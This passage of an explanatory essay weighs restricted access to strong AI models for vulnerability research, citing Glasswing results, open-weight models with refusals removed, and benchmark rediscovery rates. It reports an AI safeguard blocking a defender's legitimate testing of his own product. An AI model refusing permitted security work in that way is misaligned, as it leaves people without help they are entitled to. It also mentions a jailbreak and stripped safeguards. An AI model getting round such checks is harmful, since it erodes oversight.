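The company can also point to benefits from restricted access. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, but conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. These schemes help people who maintain widely used software more than they help an engineer who needs to test one small product right away.

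The strongest objection is that attackers can use other models. The engineer in the ./techtipsy post argues that criminals don't apply for approval and can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. KIberblick adds that, according to the FBI, attackers already prefer models without such safeguards.

The strength of this argument depends on the task. GLM 5.3 could confirm the flaw in the engineer's product and help repair it, so blocking that work delayed a defender and withheld only help that an attacker could get elsewhere. Similarly, in the Amazon case, Anthropic said the reported jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, yet it still responded with a classifier that flags ordinary coding more often.

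The objection is weaker where the guarded model can do something that open models cannot. Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to protect such abilities, and it describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models reach attackers. In Anthropic's own test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%. Running the best open-weight models on the same test would give a better idea of how much the safeguards keep from attackers, and for how long.
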